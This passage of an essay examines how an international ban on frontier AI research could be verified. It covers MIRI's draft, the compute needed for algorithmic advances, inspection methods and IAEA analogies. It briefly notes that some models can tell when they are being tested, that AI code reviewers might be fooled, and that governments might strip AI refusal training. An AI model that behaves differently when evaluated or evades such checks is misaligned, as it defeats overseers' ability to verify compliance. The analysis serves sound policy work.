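The Soviet government had to build a medicines business around its weapons program, whereas a large AI company already has customers, engineers, data and chips. MIRI's draft would let such companies keep running existing models and would encourage research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. This permitted work would explain why a company has people and equipment that could also do forbidden work.

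Research may be even harder to sort into permitted and forbidden than dual-use equipment such as fermenters or AI chips. A weapons-filling line looks out of place in a vaccine factory, but a forbidden training method is code and may look much like the permitted code beside it.

The rules on research are also unclear. MIRI's draft restricts methods that would greatly reduce the computing needed to build powerful general-purpose AI. Any company that sells AI wants to make its models cheaper to train, so an engineer trying to cut costs could end up doing restricted research by accident. Inspectors would then have to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate violations. The draft leaves it to a technical body to define what is restricted and to update that definition as the field changes.

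Inspectors would still have an advantage that nobody had in the Soviet Union. A company with well-known products would have to declare itself and accept monitoring, so a hidden project that used the company as cover would be in a building that inspectors could enter.

### Sixteen chips

Controlling chips may not be enough to control AI research, even though researchers have to test their ideas on computers. MIRI's draft would move any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility, but MIRI researchers have pointed to evidence that about two-thirds of recent advances in AI methods needed less computing speed than 16 H100s.

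*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two openly documented models, Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original research paper to estimate the total number of calculations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware. The two-thirds figure is an estimate read from his chart. In the text, he writes that half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit of 8 H100s.

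Some of the most important AI advances took very little computing. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 with experiments on a single machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of an H100's speed. Other advances needed many chips for a short time. The experiments for ZeRO, a way of spreading a large model's training across many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s but a negligible number of calculations.

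Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed the ideas that failed. This probably affects his two measures differently, because failed experiments add to the total number of calculations, but a patient team can run them one after another on the same few chips. He also had no data from companies that keep their methods secret, and he left out the later stages of training, which have become more important. On the other hand, the researchers he studied had little reason to economize on chips, and a team short of them might have managed with fewer. Barnett works at MIRI, and his result is somewhat more persuasive because it weakens the case for relying on the chip controls that his own group proposes.

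The computing power that research requires is also rising. Hardware speed in Barnett's sample roughly doubled each year, and he calculates that if this continued, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That would make research easier to control, but a site of that size would still be far too small for satellites to detect reliably.

The strongest reason for optimism about detection is that small experiments are often misleading. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft, cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small tests and then fail in large models. A covert team would therefore need many more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale. MIRI's draft would require approval for training runs above 10²² calculations. Inspectors could then check the code for unfamiliar methods,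 so a covert team could not test its ideas at scale on monitored chips without revealing them. A team with its own hidden data center could avoid this check.

### Interviews, auditors and a list of names

Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on some kinds of AI research. Eight target covert projects, and twelve target companies that have declared themselves. The rest concern the use of declared chips and the spread of dangerous knowledge and models. The table gives some of the main methods.

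| Method | Existing model for it | What Scher expects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reporting channels | The Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards | With intelligence gathering, probably the best way to find a covert project |
| Interviews with researchers | Chemical weapons inspectors may question plant staff | Easy to set up, and could reveal work done since the ban began |
| Auditors inside companies | US nuclear regulators have worked full-time at every power plant since 1978 | Could check that a declared company is keeping to permitted work |
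| AI systems that review code | Software that looks for bugs | Among the best methods for declared companies, if inspectors can be sure it sees all the code and nobody has fooled it |
| Signed statements from several employees | Company chiefs certify their financial reports | Cheap, but useless against a highly competent cheat |

MIRI's draft would also track where key researchers work. It cites the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Tracking 5,000 people looks manageable, and the disappearance of a group of experts would be a useful lead. But employment records identify only a person's employer, not their actual work. On paper, Biopreparat's scientists worked for a civilian organization that made medicines. A government could also train new people who weren't being tracked.

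These are one researcher's informal judgments, and no inspectorate has tried the methods against an AI company that was hiding something. A determined government might be able to weaken them. Both of Scher's papers suggest that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers, but an official in the room could also discourage honest answers. Threats could too. Iraq's germ weapons scientists had signed papers accepting execution if they talked.

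MIRI's draft also gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site, but only after the proposed Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so the wording would apparently let either one block an inspection of itself. By contrast, as Scher notes, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no member has ever requested one.

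He expects a ban to discourage most researchers simply by making the work illegal. He guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The threat of prison would deter companies and academics much more than scientists whose own government had ordered the work.

### Evaluating a whole country

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools and looks for an AI version of each. It suggests borrowing the agency's practice of evaluating each country as a whole. For AI, analysts would combine public sources, voluntary disclosures, and third-party measurements or inspections, so that they could check each against the others.

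Krawec thinks the easiest tool to copy is the agency's database of public information. Its software collects news, company announcements, journal articles and social media posts twice a day and ranks them by relevance. Analysts, each responsible for several countries, spend five minutes to an hour a day confirming or discarding the entries. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI, covering research papers, patents and shipments of computing hardware, without any government's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible. She considers full inventories of data center hardware the least feasible of the three tools she discusses in detail, because no authority can require them.

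The easiest of these tools, a database, would do the least to expose a well-hidden project because it can collect only what people reveal. Unlike the UN inspectors who traced Iraq's growth media, its users would have no official inventory to compare with the public record. Even if researchers suddenly stopped publishing, the reason would be hard to determine, since an agreement that banned a kind of research would make honest scientists stop publishing it too.

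### Whether political will is the main obstacle

MIRI's researchers think governments could verify an agreement if they wanted to badly enough. Scher and his coauthors believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, says that most of the methods it describes need years of development, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. On this view, leaders who thought superintelligence might kill everyone would accept inspections that no government would tolerate today.

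After 1991, inspectors with extraordinary powers uncovered most of Iraq's nuclear program, but they missed its plan to take reactor fuel that was under inspection. That plan was mostly a decision, so there was little equipment to find. The same might be true of much AI research.

Inspectors in South Africa could calculate how much uranium a plant should have made, but nobody can calculate how many new ideas a laboratory should have had. The nearest equivalent in Scher's list is to test AI models for improvements that the declared chips and methods can't explain. He points out that researchers can't yet predict well how a given amount of computing will affect a model's abilities, and that some models can now tell when they are being tested. Surprising results would therefore only justify further investigation, and inspectors couldn't test a model they hadn't been shown.

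Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that political will can be separated from the methods of checking compliance. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each side chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could live with and how much spying it would risk, not by a technical calculation. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

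Daley expects AI to make this problem worse. Inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn how fast its laboratories work and where its military computing is. The country then restricts access, and opponents of the agreement use the resulting doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Daley is considering a fairly mild agreement, under which each side would declare its large training runs. The problem should be more severe under a ban on research, which would require outsiders to question scientists and read code.

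MIRI answers that the danger would eventually outweigh the fear of spying. That could happen, but only if leaders on both sides come to share MIRI's view of the danger at about the same time.

### Fewer people who could talk

The number of possible informants may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the work. In its 2025 draft, MIRI judged that, as of August, existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. In June 2026 Scher wrote that leading companies were working to automate their own engineers and researchers. He thought that people still mattered but expected the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. He wrote that AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, when an agreement takes effect.

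By the leak formula, if automation cut the number of people who knew about a project from 500 to 50, the chance of a leak over two years would fall from 54 percent to about 9 percent at the assumed rate of one in a thousand. At the lowest published rate, the chance with 50 people would be 0.04 percent. Some people would still have to lead the project, run the data center and repair the machines, but a technician who replaces cables may not know which programs the chips are running.

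Automated AI research would also undermine the tracking of experts. Scher writes that a covert project now needs both skilled people and chips, but will need only chips once AI systems can do the research. Anyone can copy such a system, and smaller ones may run on consumer hardware. MIRI's draft is therefore meant to stop development before AI can automate research. If an agreement came too late for that, inspectors would have to monitor how people used existing models, and Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few chips. Inspectors could have little confidence that nobody was using a model for forbidden research unless they monitored almost all of the relevant chips.

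Automation could help inspectors too. Governments could monitor AI workers far more closely than human ones without raising the same legal and moral objections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers systems designed to refuse to break international agreements. It describes this as probably feasible for the models of late 2024, given a few years of work, but possibly extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government could remove this behavior or leave it out, but the people who did so would know about the violation and could report it.
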